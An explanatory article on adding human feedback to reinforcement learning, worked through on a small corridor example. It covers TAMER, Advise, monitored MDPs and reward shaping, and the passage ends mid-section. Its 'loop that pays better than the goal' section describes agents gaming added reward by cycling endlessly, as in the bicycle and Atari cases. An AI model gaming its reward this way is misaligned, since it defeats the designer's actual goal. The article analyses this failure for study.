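# Human feedback as an additional signal in reinforcement learning

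## What does standard reinforcement learning compute?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment (a board game, a warehouse, a simulated robot arm), observes what happens, and from time to time receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. Nobody shows the agent the right move, so it has to work out from the rewards which of its earlier moves helped. In the standard setting, the reward comes with the task and is the only source of evaluation. A person commenting on the agent's moves would add another source, and where the agent can use those comments depends on what it computes from the reward.

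### The task

Almost all the theory describes the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) defines an MDP in the usual way, as a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. T(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s,a) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that both depend only on the current state and action.

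A small corridor illustrates every piece. Three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row, followed by a goal G (A now means this cell, not the set of actions). The agent can move Left or Right one cell at a time, and moving Left in A leaves it in A. Entering G gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The moves are deterministic, so every transition probability is 0 or 1.

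The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An agent that walks straight from A to the goal gets 0, then 0, then 10, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If it wastes one step first, the return drops to 7.29. The task's designer chooses γ. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, works through an almost identical row of three cells with γ set to 0 and to 1. At γ = 0, only the final step into the goal has any value, so an agent further back has no reason to prefer either direction. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the return, so every action in every cell has the same value, because the agent can always turn round and collect the reward later. With a value such as 0.9, the shorter path has the higher return.

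The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. It starts with a poor policy that chooses Left or Right with equal probability in every cell.

### Evaluating a policy

Three quantities help evaluate a policy π, such as coin-tossing. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state.

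To get V straight from the definition, one would have to average over endlessly many random walks. The Bellman equation avoids this. The return from here is the reward for the next step plus γ times the return from wherever that step leads, so the values of neighbouring states must fit together:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

For the coin-flip policy in the corridor it boils down to three lines:

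V(A) = 0.45 V(A) + 0.45 V(B)

V(B) = 0.45 V(A) + 0.45 V(C)

V(C) = 0.45 V(B) + 5

The 0.45 is a probability of 0.5 times the discount of 0.9, and the 5 is the same probability times the 10 points. Nothing follows the goal, so its value is 0. Solving the three equations gives about 4.29, 5.24 and 7.36, and the action values can be calculated from these.

| Cell | V, coin-flip policy | Q of Left | Q of Right | Advantage of Right | V, always Right |
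|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.29 | 3.86 | 4.72 | +0.43 | 8.1 |
| B | 5.24 | 3.86 | 6.62 | +1.38 | 9 |
| C | 7.36 | 4.72 | 10 | +2.64 | 10 |

Finding the values of a given policy is called policy evaluation. In a task with millions of states, nobody solves the equations directly. The usual method is to start with a guess, put it into the right-hand side of the equations, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. From a guess of zero everywhere, the first sweep through the corridor gives 0, 0 and 5 for A, B and C. The second gives 0, 2.25 and 5, the third gives about 1.01, 2.25 and 6.01, and further sweeps raise the estimates toward the true values.

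### Improving it

Once the action values are known, policy improvement switches the policy, in every state, to the action with the highest Q. A policy that always takes the highest-valued action is called greedy. In the table, Right has a higher value than Left in every cell, so the improved policy always goes Right.

Each Q in the table assumes that the agent goes back to tossing coins after its first step, but the new policy changes its behaviour everywhere at once. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that this change can't lower the value of any state. Let π be the old policy, with values V, and π′ the new one. By construction, following π′ for one step and then π is worth at least V(s) from any state s. The same holds in the state where that step ends, so taking another step of π′ before going back to π can't make things worse. Two steps of π′ are thus worth at least as much as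 one, three at least as much as two, and so on. With each added step, the part of the future in which the agent still follows π gets further away, and discounting shrinks its contribution towards zero. The value of following π′ forever is therefore at least V(s) in every state.

In the corridor the gain is large. From C the new policy collects 10 at once, from B it collects 0.9 × 10 = 9, and from A it collects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Another round of improvement changes nothing, because Left is now worth 7.29 in A, 7.29 in B and 8.1 in C, less than Right each time. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own values satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which puts a maximum over actions where the earlier equation had an average:

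V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Only the optimal values solve this equation, as Murphy notes, so 8.1, 9 and 10 are the best values any policy can achieve here. Policy iteration alternates full evaluation with improvement until nothing changes. It must stop because every round before the last yields a strictly better policy, and there are finitely many policies without randomness (eight in the corridor, from two choices in each of three cells).

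Neither evaluation nor improvement needs to run to completion, however. After two sweeps, the estimates for the coin-flip policy were 0, 2.25 and 5. These were badly wrong, but they already ranked Right above Left in every cell, so a greedy step would have found the optimal policy. Improvement depends on how the actions rank, and the ranking is often correct long before the values are. Generalized policy iteration (GPI) is any such interplay of evaluation and improvement, whether they alternate after full convergence or after a single update of a single state. Changing the policy makes the old values out of date, and updating the values can show that the policy is no longer greedy. Both stop changing only at an optimal policy. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places many of the field's algorithms within GPI, and the well-known ones below show why.

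### Learning from experience

Everything so far used T and R, as if the agent had a map of the corridor. A learning agent usually has no map. It has a stream of experience: in state s it took action a, got reward r and landed in s′. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does policy evaluation from that stream, one step at a time:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The TD error δ is the difference between the old estimate for s and a slightly better informed one that includes a reward the agent actually received. Suppose all estimates are zero, α is 0.5, and the agent steps from C into the goal. Then δ is 10 and V(C) becomes 5. In the next episode the agent steps from B to C. The reward is 0, but δ is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so V(B) rises to 2.25. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation,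 waits for the end of the episode and uses the actual return. This avoids basing estimates on other estimates, but the returns vary a lot from run to run, and the method needs episodes that end.

SARSA applies the TD update to action values:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. (The name spells out the data: state, action, reward, state, action.) The update is the evaluation half of GPI. The improvement half happens whenever the agent acts, because it picks its actions from the latest Q. It can't be greedy all the time, or it might never try the action that turns out to be best. A common compromise, the ε-greedy rule, takes the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

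Q-learning changes one term. In place of the value of the next action taken, it uses the value of the best next action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

By taking the maximum, Q-learning builds the improvement step into the evaluation. Suppose the table of Q already holds the optimal values, and the agent goes Right from B to C, where its exploration rule sends it Left. SARSA's target for going Right in B is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, because it uses the value of Left in C, while Q-learning uses the highest value in C and gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. Averaged over many visits, SARSA's estimates are the values for an agent that keeps making occasional random moves, whereas Q-learning's are for one that stops making them.

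SARSA is on-policy, meaning it evaluates the policy that chooses the agent's actions. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about the greedy policy from actions generated by another policy, such as an older version of the agent or a logged system that involved no learning. Both find the optimal values if they keep a separate table entry for every state-action pair, the agent keeps trying every pair, and the learning rate falls suitably. SARSA also needs its random exploration to fade out, since otherwise it settles on the values of a policy that still explores.

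Murphy describes how learning can become unstable when it combines off-policy data, bootstrapping and function approximation, which replaces the table with a function such as a neural network. The classic example has seven states and no rewards. The true value of every state is therefore zero, and the approximation can represent that exactly. With data from a different policy, TD learning nevertheless makes the parameters diverge to infinity. Engineers have remedies that often work, such as computing the targets with a frozen copy of the network, but the clean guarantees are for the tabular case.

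### Actor and critic

SARSA and Q-learning keep only values and read the policy off them. Actor-critic methods store the policy separately. In the version that Najar and Chetouani set out, the actor holds a preference w(s,a) for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities, so that a higher preference means a likelier action. The critic holds V. After every step the same TD error updates them both:

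V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

w(s,a) ← w(s,a) + ηδ

with η as the actor's own learning rate. Evaluation and improvement are now two separate lines of code. The TD error can do both jobs because it is a one-sample estimate of the advantage. With the coin-flip values in the critic, a step Right from B gives δ = 0.9 × 7.36 − 5.24, or about 1.38, which is the advantage in the table. The actor becomes more likely to go Right in B. A step Left gives −1.38, and the actor becomes less likely to repeat it.

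*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the actor-critic design as the basis of many deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use neural networks. REINFORCE is the standard example of a method with an actor and no critic. It runs a whole episode and then adjusts the policy in proportion to the returns that followed each action. It has no value function, so it fits GPI less neatly, but it does evaluate its policy very roughly, because the return after an action is a single noisy sample of that action's Q. It uses this sample without keeping it as an estimate.

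### Why a delayed reward makes learning slow

All these methods share a weakness that appears even in this small corridor. The agent learns nothing until it first reaches the goal, because all estimates start at zero and every reward before the goal is 0, which makes every TD error 0 too. Left and Right therefore have equal estimates, and a greedy agent has to choose between them at random. From A, this random walk takes 12 steps on average to reach the goal, while the direct route takes 3.

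When the agent reaches the goal, one-step Q-learning credits only the last move. With α = 1, Right in C has a value of 10 after the first episode, and everything else is still 0. A value of 9 reaches B in the second episode, and 8.1 reaches A in the third. In Murphy's example, where the goal gives a reward of 1, the table fills up in the same way, with 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, one cell per episode. Early episodes also take longer, because the agent still wanders wherever the value has not arrived.

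Three cells take 23 steps on average to fill in like this, and the number of steps grows much faster than the length of the corridor. With 100 cells in a row, the solution is still "go Right", but the first random walk to the goal takes 10,100 steps on average, and nearly 350,000 steps pass before any value reaches the first cell.

Researchers call such a reward sparse, and many real tasks have one. A robot, for example, either gets the peg into the hole or doesn't. Two methods within standard reinforcement learning partly address the problem. Eligibility traces keep a fading record of recent moves, so a reward can be passed back along many steps at once, but they don't help until the agent has received its first reward. Exploration bonuses make the first success likelier by giving the agent extra reward for doing what it has rarely done. Najar and Chetouani still say that slow, repetitive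 learning limits these algorithms in complex real-world problems. They add that free exploration raises safety issues; a robot that tries things at random can break something.

Their survey classifies a human teacher's advice by the part of the learning process it influences, and all four parts have appeared in the corridor example. A second signal could enter the reward, as a term added to r in the TD error. It could enter the evaluation and change the estimates of V or Q directly. It could enter the improvement step and push the policy towards or away from an action, much as δ changes the actor's preferences. Or it could affect only the choice of action, so that an undecided agent in B steps Right this time, without the signal itself changing any stored value or preference.

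## What is added when a person gives feedback?

Suppose a trainer watches the agent in the corridor. Whenever she has an opinion about what the agent just did, she presses one of two keys, which send +1 and −1. The task is unchanged, with a reward of 10 for entering G and 0 for everything else. But the agent now also receives the trainer's numbers, a second signal that the Markov decision process does not include.

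Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, added one. His augmented model is the tuple

⟨S, A, T, R, H⟩

in which S, A, T and R mean what they did before (he leaves the discount factor out of the list) and H is the human signal. He defines R as a function of state and action. He gives no such function for H, and he notes that a person's feedback can depend in complicated ways on current, past or future states and actions. If the trainer presses −1 while the agent stands in B, she may be judging its last step, its last three steps or the place she thinks it is heading for.

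Najar and Chetouani list buttons, speech, gestures and brain recordings as ways to give the signal. It can be a number on a scale, a plain good or bad, or praise with no negative counterpart. People can also teach in richer ways. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, corrections and comparisons between two stretches of behaviour. Of these, H in this simple setting is closest to a rating, since the trainer judges what the agent did and doesn't show it anything better.

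### A poor signal and a flawed one

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) describes the environmental reward as "informationally poor yet flawless" and human feedback as "rich in information yet flawed". In the corridor, for example, the reward in A is 0 whichever way the agent moves, so the agent learns nothing from one step. The trainer can judge that step at once because she knows where the goal is and has already worked out the long-run consequences, which the agent took 23 steps on average to enter in its table.

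Knox and colleagues call the reward "flawless" by definition, because R and T together determine which behaviour counts as optimal. The designer may still have specified the wrong task. If the designer forgot that there is a vase in C, an agent that knocks it over on the way to G still behaves optimally.

The human signal has several weaknesses that R lacks. One is that people take time to react. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) assumes that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds. Sridharan measured reaction times and fitted a curve that peaks a little under half a second. This delay hardly matters in a slow game, but an agent that makes seven moves a second will have made several more before the person presses the key.

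People also leave many steps without comment, and eventually they stop giving feedback altogether. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), which extends Knox and Stone's approach to deep networks, models this with a probability that feedback arrives at any given step and a time after which it stops permanently. Earlier algorithms learned less well once the feedback stopped.

Human feedback can also contain mistakes, which are hard to tell apart from disagreement with R. In a user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns. The paper takes this as a sign of preferences that the environmental reward doesn't capture, but careless rating could produce the same pattern. This ambiguity doesn't arise with simulated raters, because their ratings come from the return. Metz and colleagues make simulated raters more realistic by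 adding noise to the underlying reward, so that most wrong comparisons are between stretches of similar quality. This is a plausible assumption about people, but they did not test it on real trainers.

A trainer's standards may also drift. Knox and Stone conjecture that people expect more for the same praise as the agent improves, though they did not test this. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a related pattern, in which a trainer warmly praises a slightly better action, then stops once the agent takes it every time. Her feedback then depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. R does not depend on the policy, so entering G still earns 10 points after the agent has done it a hundred times.

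Giving feedback also takes time and effort. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with robots that work alongside people, discusses three measures of this effort: the number of responses, the time each one takes and the mental load. Binary ratings are quick to give, but each provides so little information that the robot needs more of them.

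### Is the process still Markov?

The task is still Markov when the trainer's moods and memory affect her feedback, because T and R depend only on the cell and the move. H no longer fits that description, because she might give +1 for the step Right in B in the morning and nothing for the same step after lunch. No function of state and action alone can then predict her feedback exactly.

This becomes a problem when an algorithm uses H as if it were R, because the usual guarantees assume a fixed reward function. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Pilarski and colleagues used human feedback as the reward in an actor-critic algorithm. The agent learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it was not.

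One fix is to include the trainer's condition in the state. Suppose she is either fresh and comments on every step, or tired and comments on none. The corridor then has six states instead of three, such as "B with a fresh trainer", and H is predictable again. But the number of states grows quickly. If her judgement also depends on the agent's last five moves, there are 32 times as many states, or 192. The agent also can't see whether she is tired. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) suggests including a human expert's location in the state, which is easier because a sensor can detect it.

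The other repair is to treat H as a noisy observation of something that does stay the same, such as whether an action is right. Zhang and colleagues describe a method of this kind called Advise, which Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013. Let p be the probability that any single press is correct, and let Δ be the number of times the trainer has marked an action right minus the number of times she has marked it wrong. Then

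P(action is right) = p^Δ / (p^Δ + (1 − p)^Δ)

This is Bayes' rule with even odds at the start. With p = 0.8, each "right" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4. Three "rights" and one "wrong" for moving Right in B give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. With p = 0.5, the trainer is pressing keys at random, and the probability stays at 0.5. The formula depends on the errors being independent. If a trainer holds the wrong key for a minute, the formula counts that one mistake as dozens of separate pieces of evidence.

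### How TAMER learns from a trainer

Knox and Stone's framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), is close in spirit to the noisy-observation repair. It fits a human model, Ĥ(s,a), that predicts how the trainer will respond to each action in each state. The agent never sees R. In every state, it takes the action with the highest Ĥ. If the trainer responds with a signal h, the agent corrects its prediction:

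Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s,a) ]

Unlike the TD update, this update has no discount factor or next state. It is ordinary regression, with state-action pairs as inputs and the trainer's responses as labels. The version above stores its predictions in a table. Knox and Stone used a linear model over features of the state, so each response also changes the predictions for similar situations.

Learning this way is very fast in the corridor. Suppose every Ĥ starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the trainer presses −1 after each step Left and otherwise does nothing. Suppose also that the agent is unlucky and tries Left first in every cell. After it goes Left in A, the trainer's press lowers Ĥ(A, Left) to −0.5. Ĥ(A, Right) is still 0, so the agent goes Right next. The same happens in B and C, and the agent reaches the goal after 8 steps and three presses. From then on it always goes Right.

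The agent still predicts −0.5 where she gives −1, but this does no harm because a greedy choice depends only on which action ranks higher. The agent also doesn't need random exploration, because a trainer who punishes bad actions lowers the predictions for those actions until the agent tries something else. Knox and Stone admit one exception, a good action that the trainer doesn't know about or can't judge.

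The agent maximises the next response rather than a discounted sum of responses, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the future into account. The method fails if she has not, as *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out for feedback that is really immediate reward. If a trainer stays quiet until the agent enters G and then presses +1, TAMER learns to go Right in C, but its predictions for A and B stay at 0 however long she continues, because TAMER doesn't pass value back from one cell to the previous one.

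### Which step did she mean?

When steps come quickly, the agent has to guess which one a press refers to. Knox and Stone start from a probability density f(x) for the delay x between an event and the response. If a step began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its share of the credit is the area under f between those times:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone used this method in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough speed to reach the top. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and f was flat over a window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The step before it overlaps the 0.4-second window for 0.1 seconds, so it gets 0.25 of the credit. The two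 steps before that get 0.375 each.

The agent then averages the features of these steps using the same weights, predicts the person's response to that average, and uses the error to update the model. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes an alternative that applies the weights to the person's feedback instead of the features, so that each state-action pair gets one label that combines all the feedback that might refer to it.

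Reaction times rise quickly to a peak and then tail off, so a gamma distribution describes them better than a flat window does. Knox and Stone give an example with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, and Sridharan's measurements gave 2.5 and 0.3.

### What TAMER achieved

Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris with nine trainers, who each had two keys and no information about the algorithm. By the third game, the agents averaged about 66 lines per game. Their own SARSA(λ) agent, which adds eligibility traces to SARSA, reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other methods eventually did far better. A genetic algorithm from 2004 reached 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games to do so and learned nothing in the first 500. Most of the trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent any further.

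In Mountain Car, with nineteen trainers, the gap was smaller. During the first five episodes, TAMER agents beat a SARSA(λ) agent tuned for long-run results, and after that the two performed about equally. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than SARSA(λ). The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

These results favour TAMER slightly more than they appear to, because every trainer had at least one practice run that the figures leave out. Still, the pattern of fast early learning and a low ceiling fits the description of H as rich but flawed. The ceiling isn't simply the trainer's own skill, since it is often easier to judge a performance than to give one. Zhang and colleagues report that Warnell and colleagues adapted TAMER in 2018 to learn from screen images, and that the resulting agents outperformed their trainers.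 *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* identifies another weakness in TAMER, which tends to forget and to generalise badly when similar states receive varying feedback, as they will from a trainer whose standards drift.

### What does silence mean?

Most steps get no response, and the designer has to decide how the agent should interpret this. Knox and Stone skip the update, because the trainer may have looked away or may have left satisfied. Pilarski and colleagues treat silence as a reward of 0, which is not neutral because the agent still learns from it. If a trainer praises a good action ten times and then stops responding, the zeros gradually cancel the praise.

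An agent can also learn from a trainer's silence. Take a task where Right is the correct step and the agent is equally likely to step Left or Right. If the trainer presses −1 after 80% of Left steps and never comments on Right steps, a step that she doesn't comment on is five times as likely to be Right as Left, so the probability that it was correct is 83%. If she instead praises 80% of Right steps and ignores every Left step, that probability is only 17%. If she misses good and bad steps equally often, the agent learns nothing from her silence and should skip the update.

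Zhang and colleagues cite Loftin and colleagues (2016), who found that some trainers mostly reward, some mostly punish and some do very little of either. Cederborg and colleagues (2015) changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them that the agent would take it as approval or as disapproval. To perform well, the agent had to interpret silence the same way. So the designer should either tell trainers what silence will mean or let the agent infer what kind of trainer it has.

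### When the reward exists but goes unseen

So far, the agent has received R at every step, and H has been an additional signal. Sometimes, though, the agent can find out what R is only through a person. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a monitor to the environment. The monitor is a second process, with its own states, actions and rewards, that determines when and how the agent sees the environmental reward. The environment still generates a reward at every step, but the agent may receive ⊥, meaning "unobserved", instead of a number.

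*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who provides the rewards. If the supervisor leaves, the agent can no longer see the rewards, but the task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. In the corridor, an agent that enters G while nobody is watching has still earned its 10, so it should leave its estimate unchanged. If it recorded a 0, one Q-learning update with α = 0.5 would cut the value of Right in C from 10 to 5.

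An agent may have to accept a penalty to see its rewards. *Beyond Optimism* describes a row of cells where the agent can press a button to turn on monitoring, which reveals the rewards but also brings a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell with monitoring off, but the agent can't discover this without pressing the button at least once, which is always a suboptimal move. Agents that explore by trying whatever looks most promising can therefore get stuck. A human expert who charges for each answer creates the same problem.

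The agent can learn a model of R from the states where it sees the reward and apply that model to states where it doesn't. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) did this for problems too large for a table. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call the case where the agent never sees any reward "hopeless", because every policy is optimal for some reward function that fits the data. The ordinary MDP is the opposite extreme, where the monitor has one state and one action, imposes no penalty and always shows the reward.

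For the cases in between, Kazemipour and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a minimax-optimal policy, one that does as well as possible in the worst case. They also bound the amount of experience the algorithm needs. In their example, one path leads to a snake and another to gold. A third leads either to a snake or to something better than gold, but the agent can never observe which. After enough attempts to find out, the agent assumes the third path leads to a snake and takes the path to the gold.

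A monitored MDP gives the person a narrower role than Sridharan's H does. The supervisor passes on the reward for a step but, unlike the trainer with her two keys, gives no opinion about where the step will lead. This makes the theory much cleaner, because everyone agrees on what the agent is trying to maximise.

### Objective or guidance?

That agreement can break down when the trainer gives feedback more freely. Suppose the trainer presses −1 every time the agent enters C because the floor there is wet, but the agent can only reach the goal by going through C. It is then unclear what the agent should learn.

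If H is part of the objective, the agent should weigh the trainer's dislike against the 10 points. If her dislike is strong enough, the best policy is to stay out of C and never reach the goal. If H is guidance, R alone determines the best policy, and the trainer is giving bad advice. The agent may follow it for a while but must eventually learn to ignore it. The presses are identical in both cases, and the tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, H⟩ doesn't specify which case applies, so the designer has to decide.

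In TAMER, the human signal H is the whole objective and R plays no part in learning. Knox and colleagues took the opposite position in 2011. In their work, R defined optimal behaviour, and the human signal had to leave the set of optimal policies unchanged in the limit, long after the trainer had stopped. Sridharan's rule for weighting H also treats the trainer as a guide, and gives H more weight when she agrees with policies that already do well at the task.

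*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes a similar distinction between three kinds of method: additive shaping, which adds a term to the reward; methods that replace the reward; and what the paper calls "reward-adjacent guidance". In classical shaping, the result is still judged by the original objective.

The choice also changes what counts as an error. When people rate two runs with equal returns differently, the difference is useful information if the aim is to satisfy them, but noise that a good algorithm should remove if the aim is to maximise R. Guidance is the safer choice when R describes the task well, but a poor one when the designer has left out something that matters, such as the vase.

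### Four ways to read a press

Even a trainer who never makes a mistake may be reporting one of several things. She might be scoring the step itself, as a reward function does. She might be estimating where it leads in the long run, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret TAMER's signal, with the future following the policy that the trainer has in mind. She might be comparing the step with what the agent usually does, which is the advantage, and the basis of an actor-critic method called COACH. Or she might just be labelling the action right or wrong, as in Advise. (Zhang and colleagues group Advise with the reward methods, but its formula counts labels for one action in one state and never adds anything up over time.)

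If a trainer reports exact numbers on the corridor's own scale, her number depends on which quantity she is reporting. When the agent steps Left in B, the reward is 0 and the long-run value is 7.29, because an agent that then heads straight for the goal still reaches it. Only the advantage and the label are negative. A trainer who presses −1 for this step is therefore not literally reporting a value, though TAMER can still use her signal because it needs only the ranking.

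An algorithm built on the wrong reading of feedback can fail even when the feedback is perfect. Zhang and colleagues cite tests with synthetic trainers by MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in which convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the algorithm's assumptions. Each reading suggests a natural place to add the signal, although a designer can also use a fitted Ĥ elsewhere.

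| Reading of the signal | Exact signal for Right in B | Exact signal for Left in B | Entry point it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for this step | 0 | 0 | The reward, as an extra term |
| Long-run value, if the agent always goes Right afterwards | 9 | 7.29 | Policy evaluation, through the estimates of Q |
| Advantage over the agent's current policy | +1.38 for a coin-flipping agent, 0 once it always goes Right | −1.38 for a coin-flipping agent, −1.71 once it always goes Right | Policy improvement, in place of the TD error |
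| Label on the action | Right | Wrong | The choice of action, or the policy's probabilities |

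## What happens when the signal is added to the reward?

The simplest way to use the trainer's presses is to add them to the reward:

R′ = R + βH

Here β is the human weight, which sets how many points of reward one press is worth. Nothing else in the agent has to change. Q-learning, SARSA or an actor-critic method receives R′ instead of R, and its updates pass the trainer's feedback back to earlier cells together with the 10 points for the goal. In the corridor, the agent can now learn from its first step instead of first wandering for an average of 12 steps.

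Thomaz and Breazeal built an early agent of this kind, a simulated robot called Sophie that learned to cook in a computer game. Sophie learned from the sum of the game's reward and the player's. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report that players changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. Players also used their reward to guide the robot, so a positive number could mean "do this next" as well as "that was good".

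Adding the signal to the reward does not separate feedback on the last action from encouragement for the next one. Suppose the agent has just stepped Left from C to B, and the trainer presses +1 to urge it to turn around. The update credits the step the agent has already taken, so the value of Left in C goes up. Thomaz and Breazeal later gave players a separate button for encouragement. Players then sent less encouragement through the reward channel, so the reward came closer to being only feedback on past actions, which is how the algorithm treats it.

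### A loop that pays better than the goal

Adding H can also fail with a trainer who is prompt, makes no mistakes and only ever comments on the last step. Suppose she presses +1 for every step Right and ignores every step Left, so that each step Right earns an extra h = β points. An agent in B can walk to the goal, or it can go back and forth between B and C forever and collect h on every second step:

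Goal: h + 0.9(h + 10) = 1.9h + 9

Loop: h + 0.81h + 0.81²h + … = h/0.19 ≈ 5.26h

The loop is worth more than reaching the goal once h exceeds about 2.68. At h = 3, the loop is worth 15.8 and reaching the goal is worth 14.7. The optimal policy for R′ then never enters G, so a better learning algorithm would only find the loop more reliably.

In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and added a bonus that seemed reasonable. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus again and again (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*).

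The trainer could prevent the loop by punishing steps Left as well. At h = 3, any penalty above 0.23 makes the goal the better choice again. But people tend to give more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, identified this bias as the source of what they call the "positive circuits" problem, and they found that it gets worse as the discount factor rises. The corridor shows the same dependence. For a general γ, the loop wins when

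h > 10(1 − γ²) / (γ² + γ − 1)

provided that the denominator is positive. If it isn't, no amount of praise makes the loop better than the goal.

| γ | The loop beats the goal when h exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | never |
| 0.75 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 2.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.21 |

Without the 10 points for the goal, praise is the only reward, and the loop earns a higher return than going to the goal whenever γ exceeds 0.618, for any positive h.

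This helps to explain a pattern that Knox and Stone (2014) were the first to point out, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Researchers who write the reward function themselves rarely set γ below 0.9, but those who learn from human reward had mostly chosen lower values, such as 0.7 or the 0.75 used by Thomaz and Breazeal. One apparent exception used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for just 13% of its value. TAMER is the extreme case, with a γ of 0.

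Lowering γ as a fix has a serious drawback when the agent also has to learn from R, because distant goals then count for very little. In the corridor with 100 cells, the goal is worth about 0.0003 from the first cell at γ = 0.9, and practically nothing at 0.75. The human signal is safer with a low γ, but the environmental reward needs a high one, and adding them forces both to share the same γ.

Knox and Stone found another remedy for some tasks, which is to remove the end of the episode. In an episodic task, an agent that reaches the goal gives up all the praise it could have collected by staying away. If entering G instead sends the agent straight back to A and the task continues, the agent no longer loses future praise by reaching the goal. With h = 3, walking the corridor repeatedly in this way is worth 63.2 from B, four times as much as the loop. In several user studies, agents in continuing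 tasks learned successfully from human reward with high discount factors, which Knox and Stone describe as a first. The remedy is incomplete, however, because the trainers' positive bias caused problems again when the agent updated nearby states more often than distant ones, as it would have to in a large problem.

The loop has also occurred with neural networks. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) asked a person to label states and actions from recorded games of Atari Bowling and Skiing as good or bad. They fitted a model to the labels and added its output to the game's reward, with a constant weight of 0.2 for actions and 0.1 for states. Early in training, when the model had seen few labels, the agent could get stuck in cycles. They therefore subtracted a penalty whenever the screen hardly changed from one step to the next. This penalizes an agent that stands still, but it would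 not penalize one that paces between B and C, because its state changes at every step.

The person gave about five "bad" labels for every "good" one, so a human bias toward praise doesn't explain the cycles in this case. The conversion to reward removed the criticism by giving a bonus to actions that matched the model's choice and 0 to all others, as in the corridor. With the penalty in place, the agents averaged 187 in Bowling, 21.4% above a human expert, and equalled the expert in Skiing. A designer can therefore get good results by simply adding the signal to the reward, but may have to find and block the loops by hand.

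### Do people mean their rewards as rewards?

A trainer who creates a loop may have been careless, or may never have expected the learner to add up her presses. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, describes experiments designed to tell these explanations apart. Their example is a dog, Fido, whose owner gives him a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. Fido learns the way home if he takes each biscuit as a sign that the step was correct, but if he wants as many biscuits as possible, he walks back and forth on the path and never goes in.

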